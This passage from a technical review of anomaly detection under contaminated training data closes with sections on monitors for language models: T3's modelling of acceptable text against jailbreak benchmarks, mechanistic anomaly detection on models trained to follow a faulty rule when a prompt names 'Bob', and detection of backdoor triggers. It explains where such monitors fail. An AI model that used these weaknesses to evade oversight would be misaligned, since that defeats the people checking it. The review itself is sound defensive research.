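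The procedure above is the "hard" version. The "soft" version gives each suspect a label of one half, so its loss is the average of $\mathcal{L}_n$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$. With Deep SVDD, a suspect at distance $d$ from the centre then contributes

$$\tfrac12\left(d^2 + \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

which is lowest at $d=1$. The soft version therefore moves suspects to a moderate distance, while the hard version keeps pushing them outwards. The difference matters when a suspect is really normal. The hard version's push raises that example's score, which makes it more likely to be a suspect again in the next round.

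Qiu and colleagues compared LOE with filtering and with naive training, which treats every training example as normal. The table gives AUROC out of 100 for NTL, a detector that learns several ways to transform an example and compares the transformed versions with the original.

| Data and contamination | Naive | Filtering | Hard LOE | Soft LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
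| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec AD), 10% | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec AD), 20% | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Surveillance video, 10% | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Surveillance video, 20% | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| Surveillance video, 30% | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

On CIFAR-10, LOE recovers most of the performance lost to contamination, since the same detector scores 95.7 with clean training data. On video, the hard version does worse than naive training at all three contamination levels, and filtering does worse at two of them. Neighbouring frames of one event look almost the same, so hidden anomalies in video probably form tight groups that are hard to pick out. If so, the hard version gives some frames the wrong labels and then trains on those labels as if they were certain.

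LOE mostly performed well on 30 tabular datasets with 10% contamination. On Thyroid, for example, NTL's F1 was 43 with naive training, 55 with filtering and 82 with either hard or soft LOE. With NTL, hard LOE had a lower F1 than naive training on four of the 30 datasets and soft LOE on one, although Qiu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

The tabular test may also overstate LOE's performance. The hidden anomalies were test anomalies with random noise added, and the noise had the same variance as the anomalies. This made the hidden anomalies more scattered than those in the test set, and probably easier to find.

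LOE also depends on the assumed contamination rate. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in $\hat\varepsilon$ lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, later applied LOE to Deep SVDD on eight image datasets, but the combination did worse than plain Deep SVDD on four of them. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.721.

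A wrong contamination rate may be part of the reason. For most of these datasets, the unlabelled training data had 4,500 normal images and 250 anomalies, or 5.3% contamination, but Takahashi and colleagues set $\hat\varepsilon$ to 10%. LOE therefore labels about 475 of the 4,750 images as anomalies, and at least 225 of those are normal.

### Cleaning without a contamination rate

Masakuna and colleagues' cleaning method doesn't require the developer to specify a contamination rate. It uses an isolation forest to find examples whose reconstructions fluctuate unusually during the early training of an autoencoder. The developer deletes these examples and can train any detector on the rest. The method still makes an assumption about the number of anomalies, because an internal rule sets the isolation forest's cut-off.

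Over ten datasets and eight detectors, Masakuna and colleagues report that cleaning the training data improves F1 by 11.2% and accuracy by 7.3% on average. The gains vary greatly between detectors. Averaging the paper's F1 scores over the datasets gives an increase from 0.23 to 0.50 for local outlier factor, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 for an autoencoder. Switching from local outlier factor to the autoencoder would therefore raise F1 more than cleaning would. Masakuna and colleagues also set every detector's threshold using a fifth of the test data, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

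The method kept at least 90% of the normal examples. Those it wrongly deleted were mostly in sparse regions or at their edges, where rare normal behaviour would be. It also deleted examples from clean data. It began to break down at about 23% contamination.

### Correcting a detector after training

Sometimes a developer has bought a finished detector and can't retrain it. Patra and Ben Taieb propose correcting its scores with separate evidence about each new example. Let $s(x)$ be the detector's anomaly score and $T(x)$ a measure of how normal the example looks according to another source. The corrected score is

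$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x) - \frac{T(x)}{\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ gives the evidence more influence. If the detector estimates the density of the contaminated data, this amounts to multiplying that density by $e^{T(x)/\beta}$ and rescaling it so that it integrates to 1. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the result is closer to the normal density, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when

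$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^+}\!\left[\frac{T(x)}{\beta}\right] > \log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{train}}}\!\left[e^{T(x)/\beta}\right]$$

The evidence therefore has to favour normal examples over the training mixture by a large enough margin. A developer can't check this without knowing which examples are normal.

For images, their evidence was whether CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, placed an image closer to descriptions of normal or of anomalous objects. For tabular data, they fitted detectors such as local outlier factor to the test examples, which makes that evaluation transductive. The table shows some AUROC scores, out of 100, for 10% contamination and $\beta=0.5$.

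| Detector and data | Detector alone | Evidence alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| DRÆM, metal parts (MPDD) | 62.3 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| PatchCore, industrial products (VisA) | 27.2 | 74.5 | 62.9 |
| Reverse distillation, industrial products (Real-IAD) | 89.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Isolation forest, handwriting data (Pendigits) | 81.9 | 47.2 | 55.6 |

Across seven image detectors and eight datasets, the correction raised AUROC in 39 of 56 cases, but the corrected score beat both the uncorrected detector and CLIP in only 18. On CIFAR-10, CLIP alone beat all seven corrected detectors, so the large gains there mainly reflect CLIP's ability to recognise CIFAR-10 images. The correction can do more damage than the contamination did when the evidence is weaker than the detector, as in the last two rows.

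For the industrial datasets, Patra and Ben Taieb contaminated the training set with images from the test set and also left those images in the test set. PatchCore gets 27.2 on VisA because it scores these exact copies of its training defects as normal. Correcting for contamination can therefore improve results much more in this test than it could if the test defects were new.

They also tried setting $\beta$ automatically, by comparing how confident the detector and the evidence are. This avoided some of the losses. With reverse distillation on Real-IAD, however, AUROC was still only 72.8, far below the detector's original 89.1. (By the published formula, $\beta$ should always come out near 1 if there are no ties, because both confidence measures depend only on ranks. Some of the results don't fit that value, so the code may do something different.)

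### A clean set and a separate mixed set

Developers often have a small set of checked data and a much larger set of unchecked data. For example, a bank may have 10,000 verified payments and millions of unverified ones, and a developer of a language-model monitor may have a trusted set of outputs and a log of unreviewed ones. Adding the unchecked data to the checked set would contaminate it, but comparing the two sets can reveal the anomalies in the unchecked data.

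Let the clean set come from the normal density $p^+$ and the mixed set from the usual mixture, with $\pi$ now standing for its share of anomalies. The ratio of the two densities is

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p^+(x)} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p^+(x) + \pi\,p^-(x)}{p^+(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p^-(x)}{p^+(x)}$$

As long as $\pi$ is above zero, $r(x)$ rises whenever $p^-(x)/p^+(x)$ rises, so the two ratios put examples in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by $p^-/p^+$ gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. Ranking by $r$ therefore achieves the same recall, without requiring labelled anomalies or knowledge of $\pi$.

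An ordinary classifier can learn this ranking. Give every clean example the label 0 and every mixed example the label 1, although most of the mixed examples are normal. With $n_c$ clean and $n_m$ mixed examples, the ideal classifier assigns label 1 the probability

$$\frac{n_m\,r(x)}{n_m\,r(x) + n_c}$$

which also rises with $r(x)$. Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott developed the theory in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), where they reduce the problem to classification with a limit on the false-positive rate.

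The same ratio explains why contaminated data do harm when a developer labels them normal. A density-based detector fitted to the mixed set gives each example the score

$$-\log p_{\text{mix}}(x) = -\log p^+(x) - \log r(x)$$

The first term is the score that clean training would have given. The second subtracts most from the examples that are most likely to be anomalies. Comparing the two sets uses $\log r(x)$ with the opposite sign, as evidence for an anomaly. (In Patra and Ben Taieb's correction, evidence with $T(x)/\beta = -\log r(x)$ would undo the contamination exactly.)

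The density ratio can find anomalies that a perfect model of the normal data misses. In the earlier example, the normal data and the anomalies followed bell curves with the same centre, but the anomalies' curve was narrower. Scoring by the exact density of the normal data gave an AUROC of 0.30, while the density ratio gives 0.70 because it is highest at the centre, where the anomalies are concentrated.

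These results assume unlimited data. If $A$ is the AUROC of the ideal ranking for anomalies against normal examples, the same ranking separates mixed from clean examples with an AUROC of only

$$\tfrac12 + \pi\left(A - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $A = 0.95$ and $\pi = 1\%$, this AUROC is 0.5045. With $n$ examples in each set, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. Each set therefore needs about 33,000 examples for the AUROC to be two standard errors above 0.5, or about 330 if $\pi = 10\%$. These sizes assume that the developer already has the ideal ranking and only wants to detect that the sets differ. Learning the ranking takes more examples.

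The normal examples in both sets must also come from the same distribution. Suppose a new payment app accounts for 2% of honest payments in the mixed set but only 0.5% in the older, clean set. With $\pi = 1\%$, the ratio for these payments is about 4. A fraudulent payment scores as high only if payments like it are roughly 300 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. Anything that changed between the two collections can therefore look like an anomaly.

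### Methods that use "wild" data

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection call the mixed set "wild" data, since a deployed classifier collects it without extra effort. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using it. One earlier method, WOODS, trains on the labelled and wild images together, with a loss designed for each. Another, SAL, first picks out probable outliers with a score based on the labelled images, then trains a detector on those outliers.

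Their own method, LoD, starts with a classifier for $K$ known classes and gives every wild image the label $K+1$. The loss on unfamiliar images falls during training because this label is right for them. The loss on familiar wild images stays high because the label is wrong and conflicts with the correctly labelled training images. LoD averages each wild image's loss over training, splits the averages into two clusters and trains a detector to separate the low-loss cluster from the labelled images.

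This is close to a transformed density ratio. With Geng and colleagues' loss, an ideal classifier would give class $K+1$ the probability $r/(1+r)$, and the loss of a wild image would be $\log(1 + 1/r)$. Familiar images of a kind never found among the outliers have $r = 1-\pi$. Their loss is about 0.75 when 10% of the wild images are outliers and 2.4 when 90% are. Images unlike anything in the labelled set have a very large $r$ and a loss near zero.

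Geng and colleagues tested the methods on wild sets containing 10%, 50% and 90% outliers. In the standard tests, the known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the outliers from other collections. The harder tests split related images by class, for example six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four. The table gives the average percentage of outliers that each method accepts when it accepts 95% of images from the known classes.

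| Method | Standard tests: 10%, 50%, 90% | Harder tests: 10%, 50%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.9, 14.3, 7.1 | 36.7, 25.9, 20.1 |
| WOODS | 7.8, 6.7, 3.6 | 37.9, 28.4, 25.6 |
| SAL | 1.9, 1.4, 1.8 | 19.2, 19.2, 19.4 |
| LoD | 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 | 13.4, 12.9, 12.6 |

LoD has the lowest average in every test, but its lead over SAL is small in the standard ones. The standard tests may also be too easy, because a detector can use any difference between two image collections to tell them apart. On TinyImageNet, the hardest dataset, LoD still accepts between 45% and 48% of the outliers.

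An outlier share of 10% is also high for most uses. Splitting the losses into two clusters always produces two groups, even if the wild set contains no outliers. With very few outliers, the low-loss group may consist mostly of unusual in-distribution images, and LoD would then train its detector to reject them. A developer therefore can't infer from these results how well LoD would work when one example in a thousand is an anomaly.

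### Proxy anomalies

Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, normally uses presumed outliers as proxies for real anomalies. For a horse detector, the presumed outliers might be a large set of random photographs without horses.

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found that training with proxy anomalies needs neither a specialised method nor many proxies. In each test, they treated one class as normal and the rest as anomalous, and they kept the anomalous classes out of the proxy set. An ordinary classifier trained on normal images and proxies reached an AUROC of 96.1 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 97.7 on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 94.3 and 91.6 for the best earlier method without proxies. On ImageNet, about 256 random proxies were enough to beat the previous best result.

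The choice of proxies matters more when there are few of them. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single proxy for a one-class detector, which pulls normal images towards a centre and pushes proxies away. On ten ImageNet classes, the best proxy gave an AUROC of 79.3 and the worst gave 39.2. For the ordinary classifier, the best gave 75.5 and the worst 26.3. They used the test anomalies to find the best proxy, so a developer couldn't expect to match its score.

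Proxies stop being useful when real anomalies differ from normal data in subtler ways. On MVTec AD, where the anomalies are defects such as a damaged screw, the one-class detector scored about 70 and the classifier 66 with random photographs as proxies. The best method of the time scored about 99. Random photographs contain little information about such defects, and adding more of them hardly changed the result.

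### A few labelled anomalies

If a bank has confirmed some frauds, it can train a detector on them together with its unlabelled payments. Many methods treat all the unlabelled payments as normal, so any hidden frauds among them counteract what the detector learns from the labelled ones.

Takahashi and colleagues subtract the hidden anomalies' share instead. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss for treating an example as normal. Rearranging the mixture gives

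$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P^+}[\ell_0] = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{mix}}}[\ell_0] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{P^-}[\ell_0]$$

The developer can estimate the first term on the right from the unlabelled data and the second from the labelled anomalies, so no clean set is needed. However, the method requires an estimate of $\pi$ and labelled anomalies that resemble the hidden ones. With a flexible network, the estimated difference can become negative and fall without limit, so Takahashi and colleagues minimise its absolute value. Averaged over their eight image datasets, AUROC was 0.74 for Deep SVDD without labels, 0.76 for a version that treats the unlabelled data as normal, and 0.82 with the subtraction.

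Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a much broader comparison in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, with 36 algorithms and 61 datasets. In one experiment, they labelled between 1% and 100% of the training anomalies and left the rest of the data unlabelled. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on tabular data. DevNet and PReNet are networks designed for a few labelled anomalies, while CatBoost and XGBoost are general-purpose classifiers made of decision trees.

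| Method | 1% labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| PReNet | 0.547 | 0.676 | 0.721 | 0.729 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |

The median detector without labels scored 0.365, so even 1% of the labels helped most of these methods a lot. The specialised networks led at 1%, but CatBoost overtook them at 10% and was far ahead at 100%. Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that classify new rows by comparing them with labelled ones, also did well. With five labelled anomalies, one such model, LimiX, scored 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet.

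Yao and colleagues also added errors to the labels. Mislabelling normal examples as anomalies did more damage than mislabelling anomalies as normal, which they attribute to the way these methods learn from labelled anomalies. Much of the difference must come from the unequal sizes of the two classes. Suppose there are 950 normal examples and 50 anomalies, and 10% of one group is mislabelled. If the errors are in the normal group, 95 false anomalies join the 50 real ones, so about two thirds of the examples labelled as anomalies are wrong. If they are in the anomaly group, five anomalies end up among 955 examples labelled normal, a contamination rate of about 0.5%.

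Yao and colleagues then used an automatic tool, Cleanlab, to remove probable label errors. When the errors were anomalies labelled normal, cleaning changed every reported score by less than one point out of 100. When they were normal examples labelled anomalous, cleaning raised the score of TabM, a neural network, by 8.2 points but lowered the score of TabPFN, a foundation model, by 3.2. The researchers think the cleaning removed difficult but correct examples that TabPFN could have used, much as a filter removes rare normal behaviour.

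### Anomaly types absent from training

Labelled anomalies help most when future anomalies resemble them. To see what happens when they don't, Yao and colleagues split the anomaly types in their tabular datasets into known types, which were available for training, and unknown types, which appeared only in the test set. They then increased the unknown types' share of the test anomalies.

DevNet and PReNet outperformed the other methods when the known anomaly types were far from the normal data, the unknown types were close to it, and every test anomaly was of a known type. Their performance dropped sharply as the share of unknown types in the test set grew, and at moderate shares they fell below the tree-based classifiers and the foundation models. When the known types were close to the normal data, the specialised methods did worse than the foundation models even when every test anomaly was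 of a known type. On images of metal nuts, DevNet gave high anomaly scores only in narrow regions around the known types, and almost no high scores to the unknown types.

Detectors that model normal data by reconstructing it performed consistently as the mix changed, but poorly, typically no better than detectors without labels. A developer therefore has to weigh a gain on known anomaly types against a possible loss on unknown ones. For example, a detector trained only on normal data might have an AUROC of 0.88 on both known and unknown types, while one trained with labelled anomalies might have 0.98 on known types and 0.70 on unknown ones. If a share $u$ of future anomalies is of unknown types, the second detector's overall AUROC is $0.98 - 0.28u$, which falls below 0.88 once $u$ exceeds about 36%.

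An overall AUROC can hide such a loss. In the tests by Takahashi and colleagues, up to half of the test anomalies belonged to a class that never appeared in training. Their method's AUROC was on average 0.08 higher than Deep SVDD's. That could reflect a similar gain on seen and unseen anomalies, or a gain of about 0.17 on the seen types and none on the unseen one. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labelled and unlabelled data averaged 0.73, no better than Deep SVDD without labels. Takahashi and colleagues explain that such a classifier only learns a boundary between normal data and the anomalies it has seen, while their method also models the normal data.

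The wild-data results above mostly concern seen types, because the outliers in each wild set came from the same source as those in the test set. This matters because the density ratio $r$ can fail to identify new types. If a new type of anomaly falls where normal examples occur but no anomaly in the mixed set does, $r$ takes its lowest possible value, $1-\pi$, and the detector ranks the new type as entirely normal. If the new type falls where neither set has data, $r$ is undefined and the score depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

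Outlier exposure on natural photographs is the clearest case of a gain that carries over to new types of anomaly, since Liznerski and colleagues kept the test classes out of the proxy set. The proxies covered thousands of other kinds of object, so an unfamiliar animal was likely to resemble some of them more than it resembled a normal class such as horses. A bank that trains on a handful of confirmed frauds lacks that coverage. It can also run a detector trained only on normal transactions to catch new kinds of fraud, but its staff must be able to handle the false alarms from both.

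## Monitors trained only on acceptable behaviour

A developer can train a classifier on examples of harm to catch a language model's unsafe outputs, but it may miss kinds of harm absent from its training data. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue for modelling acceptable text instead and flagging whatever departs from it. They point out that an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the classifier wasn't trained on, while the defender has to keep adding to the list of harms. A model of acceptable text doesn't need such a list, so the developer doesn't have to predict new attacks.

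The monitor then depends on the trusted set, the examples the developer believes are acceptable. Like any normal-only training data, this set can lack some kinds of harmless examples or include unsafe ones that went unnoticed. Even a perfect trusted set helps only if unsafe behaviour differs from acceptable behaviour in whatever the monitor measures. Ganguly and colleagues measure the text itself. Other researchers look inside the model, because an unusual process can produce an ordinary-looking output.

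### Measuring how typical a text is

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, uses three embedding models, which are networks that turn texts into vectors and place texts with similar meanings close together. For each embedding model, T3 compares a batch of $n$ new texts with $m$ safe reference texts. It draws a ball around each safe text, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the safe texts. It also draws a ball around each new text, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Each new text then gets four features. (Two of them are called precision and recall, but they have nothing to do with the metrics of the same names.)

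| Feature | Value for a new text |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the text lies in any safe text's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of safe texts' balls that contain it, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | Fraction of the safe texts that lie in its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any safe text lies in its own ball, otherwise 0 |

T3 uses three embedding models to compute 12 numbers for each text. It fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers for safe texts, then gives a high anomaly score to any text whose numbers don't match the fitted model.

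Recall and coverage depend on the rest of the batch, so a monitor cannot use them to pick out a single harmful text among safe ones. If a batch contains one harmful text and $n-1$ safe ones, adding any one safe reference text gives $n$ safe texts from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be among the $k$ nearest to the harmful text, so the reference text lies in the harmful text's ball with probability $k/n$, wherever the harmful text lies. The harmful text's recall therefore averages $k/n$, the same as a safe text's, and its coverage is no different either. The two features respond only if the batch contains several similar harmful texts, which shrink the ball until it excludes the safe ones.

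Benchmarks supply batches of up to 10,000 harmful texts from one source. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, AUROC on four benchmarks fell from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967, and their reported error rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. The weaker figures are a better guide to how a monitor would perform when it receives unsafe outputs one at a time.

### Eighteen benchmarks

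The 18 benchmarks cover toxic comments, hate speech, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), harmful requests in many languages, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The trusted set for most tests had about 40,000 texts from public collections of instructions and conversations.

Ganguly and colleagues define their error rate as the fraction of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but it is almost certainly the fraction of harmful texts accepted when 95% of safe texts pass. In one test, with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the reported rate was 4.35%. That is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 gives it. In another test, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, several failing detectors have an F1 of 0.8333. A detector that labels everything positive has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction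 of prompts in the positive class, and this equals 0.8333 if the safe prompts are the positive class. The headline claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives therefore refers to harmful texts that were wrongly accepted.

The table gives the rate interpreted in this way for T3 with the one-class support vector machine and for DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harm.

| Harmful test texts | T3, AUROC | T3, harmful texts accepted | DuoGuard, AUROC |
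|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.827 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.895 |
| PolyGuard, human resources | 0.998 | 0.4% | 0.636 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.824 |
| WildGuardMix, human-labelled part | 0.888 | 36.6% | 0.737 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.682 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.775 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
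| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% | 0.931 |

T3 does very well on offensive posts but poorly on several sets of harmful requests. Its lead on the posts is smaller than Ganguly and colleagues suggest. They compare its 3.5% on the Davidson data with 61.7% for DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline, but their own results include 10.7% for Perspective API, an online service that scores toxicity. On CivilComments, a set of toxic comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

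In every row except the last, the harmful texts come from the named benchmark and the safe ones from the general collections. A detector could therefore score well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, without recognising harm. The human resources result has the same weakness, because the harmful texts are about hiring and staff, the safe texts are about anything, and the test included no harmless questions about hiring. The multilingual tests used one pool of safe prompts for every language, so the steady scores don't show that T3 can tell safe Japanese from harmful Japanese.

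OR-Bench is the fairest of these tests, because its safe prompts were chosen to sound dangerous and its harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 still reached an AUROC of 0.934, but for this test Ganguly and colleagues trained it on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result therefore applies to a developer who has already collected thousands of borderline prompts and checked that they are harmless.

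In a further test, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question. This is encouraging, but there were only 46 such prompts, and the safe prompts were general instructions. Including harmless questions in the same "I am studying chemistry" style would have shown whether T3 was detecting the harm or the style.

Ganguly and colleagues state that no harmful examples entered training. On the reading above, the 95% threshold requires only safe texts. The criterion they used to choose the number of Gaussians also requires only safe texts. They tuned the support vector machine's $\nu$ by "validation accuracy" without specifying what the validation set contained, so it is unclear whether harmful examples influenced that setting. On safe texts alone, accuracy would usually favour the smallest $\nu$, since it rejects the fewest texts. The published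 F1 scores depend on labelled harmful examples because they use the best threshold on the test set.

T3's results also depend on the embedding model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, T3 accepted 39.8% of the OffensEval posts, compared with 2.0% with a smaller one.

The trusted set in *Trust the Typical* may not have been clean. The main text lists three sources and rules out toxic examples, but the appendix adds a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which would supply a quarter of the texts. Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that the supposedly safe responses in hh-rlhf contain extensive toxic content, such as lists of profanities.

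Nearly all of these tests score prompts, so we learn little from them about monitoring outputs. The one accuracy test on outputs used hh-rlhf, with preferred responses as normal data and rejected ones as anomalies. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, and no other method did clearly better. T3 might still catch dangerous outputs, because a rejected response may be only a little worse than the preferred one. Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into software that runs language models, to check responses about every 20 words as the model writes them. This slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but they didn't measure whether T3 stopped the right responses.

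### Looking for unusual processing

A wrong answer can look just like a right one, especially to a reader who can't check it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from Paul Christiano, therefore examines how a model produces an output. The developer records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags later cases where that activity looks different.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors of this kind on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt names a character like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it names one like "Bob". In an addition task, for example, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The detector has to flag Bob's cases after training only on Alice's.

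The trusted set contains the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test set contains the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. This split imitates a setting where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions. Because Alice's test questions also differ from the trusted ones, a detector can easily flag a question as anomalous just because it is hard.

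EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in earlier work that used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". A detector could reach that score by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues ran the same detector on Mistral with both the two-name data and the version with extra names, and the extra names made detection harder on most datasets, often by a lot. New names appeared in both the normal and the anomalous test examples, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

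The detectors were tested in two settings. Online detectors learn from the trusted set alone and score each new case as it arrives. Offline detectors also receive the test data, which is kept separate from the trusted set but has no labels showing which examples are Bob's. The offline setting therefore provides a clean set and a mixed set, and the ideal way to rank examples is by the ratio of the two sets' densities. The table gives average AUROC for detectors that use the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers.

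| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data to estimate the density ratio directly. It did no better than the online local outlier factor, probably in part because the two sets also differ in difficulty and names, and these differences affect the ratio as well as Bob's presence does. Quantum entropy combines Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data vary most, relative to the trusted data. It beat the best online score in the table by 0.09 for Mistral, but by only 0.03 for Llama.

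Even the larger gain may not carry over to rare failures. Bob's cases were common in the test data, and they all came from one faulty rule per dataset. EleutherAI notes that unlabelled data help most when a model has few ways of going wrong, because each then supplies many examples. If every unsafe output were of a new kind, there would be no group to find. (A later post by EleutherAI describes the offline training data as easy questions from both characters, not as the test data. That would still be a clean set plus a mixed set, but the detector would not have seen the hard questions beforehand.)

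The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the five arithmetic datasets, the mean AUROC over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about the populations of cities, it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama.

Llama did not learn Bob's rules on three of the ten datasets, so its low scores there are little evidence that the detectors failed. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's published averages can be reproduced only by including all three. Excluding them would raise its average from 0.741 to 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.791 to 0.90 for quantum entropy. However, most of the detectors also failed on the populations and sentiment datasets, whose rules Llama did learn. EleutherAI's later post concludes that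 a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and reports that the group was giving the work a lower priority.

### When the trusted set contains the anomaly

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use changes in a model's loss as evidence instead of its activations. They slightly change the model's weights many times and record the loss on each example, which measures how far the altered model has moved from its original answer. If the model recognises two aeroplane photographs by their wings, their losses should rise and fall together, because they depend on the same weights. The loss on a photograph that the model labels "aeroplane" for some other reason should not rise and fall with theirs.

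For image classifiers, their class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more anomalous, it is

$$s(x) = -\max_c \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{z \in D_c} \text{Corr}(\ell_z, \ell_x)$$

where $D_c$ is the set of trusted examples in class $c$, and $\ell_z$ and $\ell_x$ are the two series of losses. A simpler version averages over the whole trusted set. A third keeps the classes but uses concordance, which also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

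The anomalies in Keenan and colleagues' main tests are backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. For a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the image, they contaminated the trusted set by adding images with the same trigger, adding images with a different trigger that warps the picture, or adding random noise to every trusted image. The table gives AUROC for detecting the blended trigger.

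| Trusted set | Mean correlation | Class-clustered | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger, 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Same trigger, 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Same trigger, 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Different trigger, 1% | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Different trigger, 2% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Different trigger, 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
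| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| Noise, 0.025 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

The class-clustered score falls from 0.997 to 0.878, which means that the fraction of pairs in the wrong order grows about fortyfold, from 0.3% to 12.2%. This score is the best of the three on clean data but the worst at 5% contamination, although Keenan and colleagues call the decline graceful.

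The maximum over classes may explain this. The trusted set had 2,500 images, so 5% contamination means 125 triggered images. The backdoor sends every triggered image to one class. If the method groups images by the model's predictions, all 125 join the roughly 240 ordinary images in that class and make up a third of the group. A new triggered image then correlates well with that group, and the maximum takes that group's score. The simple mean gives the same 125 images only 5% of the weight.

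The unchanged results with a different trigger are less reassuring than they seem, because the classifier's backdoor responds to the blended pattern. A warped image presumably doesn't activate it, so the model would treat the image as a slightly distorted normal picture. A stricter test would use a model with two working backdoors, include images that trigger one in the trusted set, and try to detect images that trigger the other.

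It is unclear how far this carries over to monitors of language models, because the experiment covers only one small image classifier, one dataset and one backdoor. Open-ended text has no fixed classes to group by, so the closer comparison is the mean score, which fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Keenan and colleagues used that score for their language-model tests but didn't contaminate the trusted sets there.

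The general pattern probably carries over, since hidden anomalies in earlier experiments did the most harm when they resembled the anomalies to be detected. We should also expect this pattern in practice, because reviewers build a trusted set by approving outputs, and the unsafe outputs they approve are the ones they fail to recognise. A monitor would be most useful for catching later outputs of the same kind.

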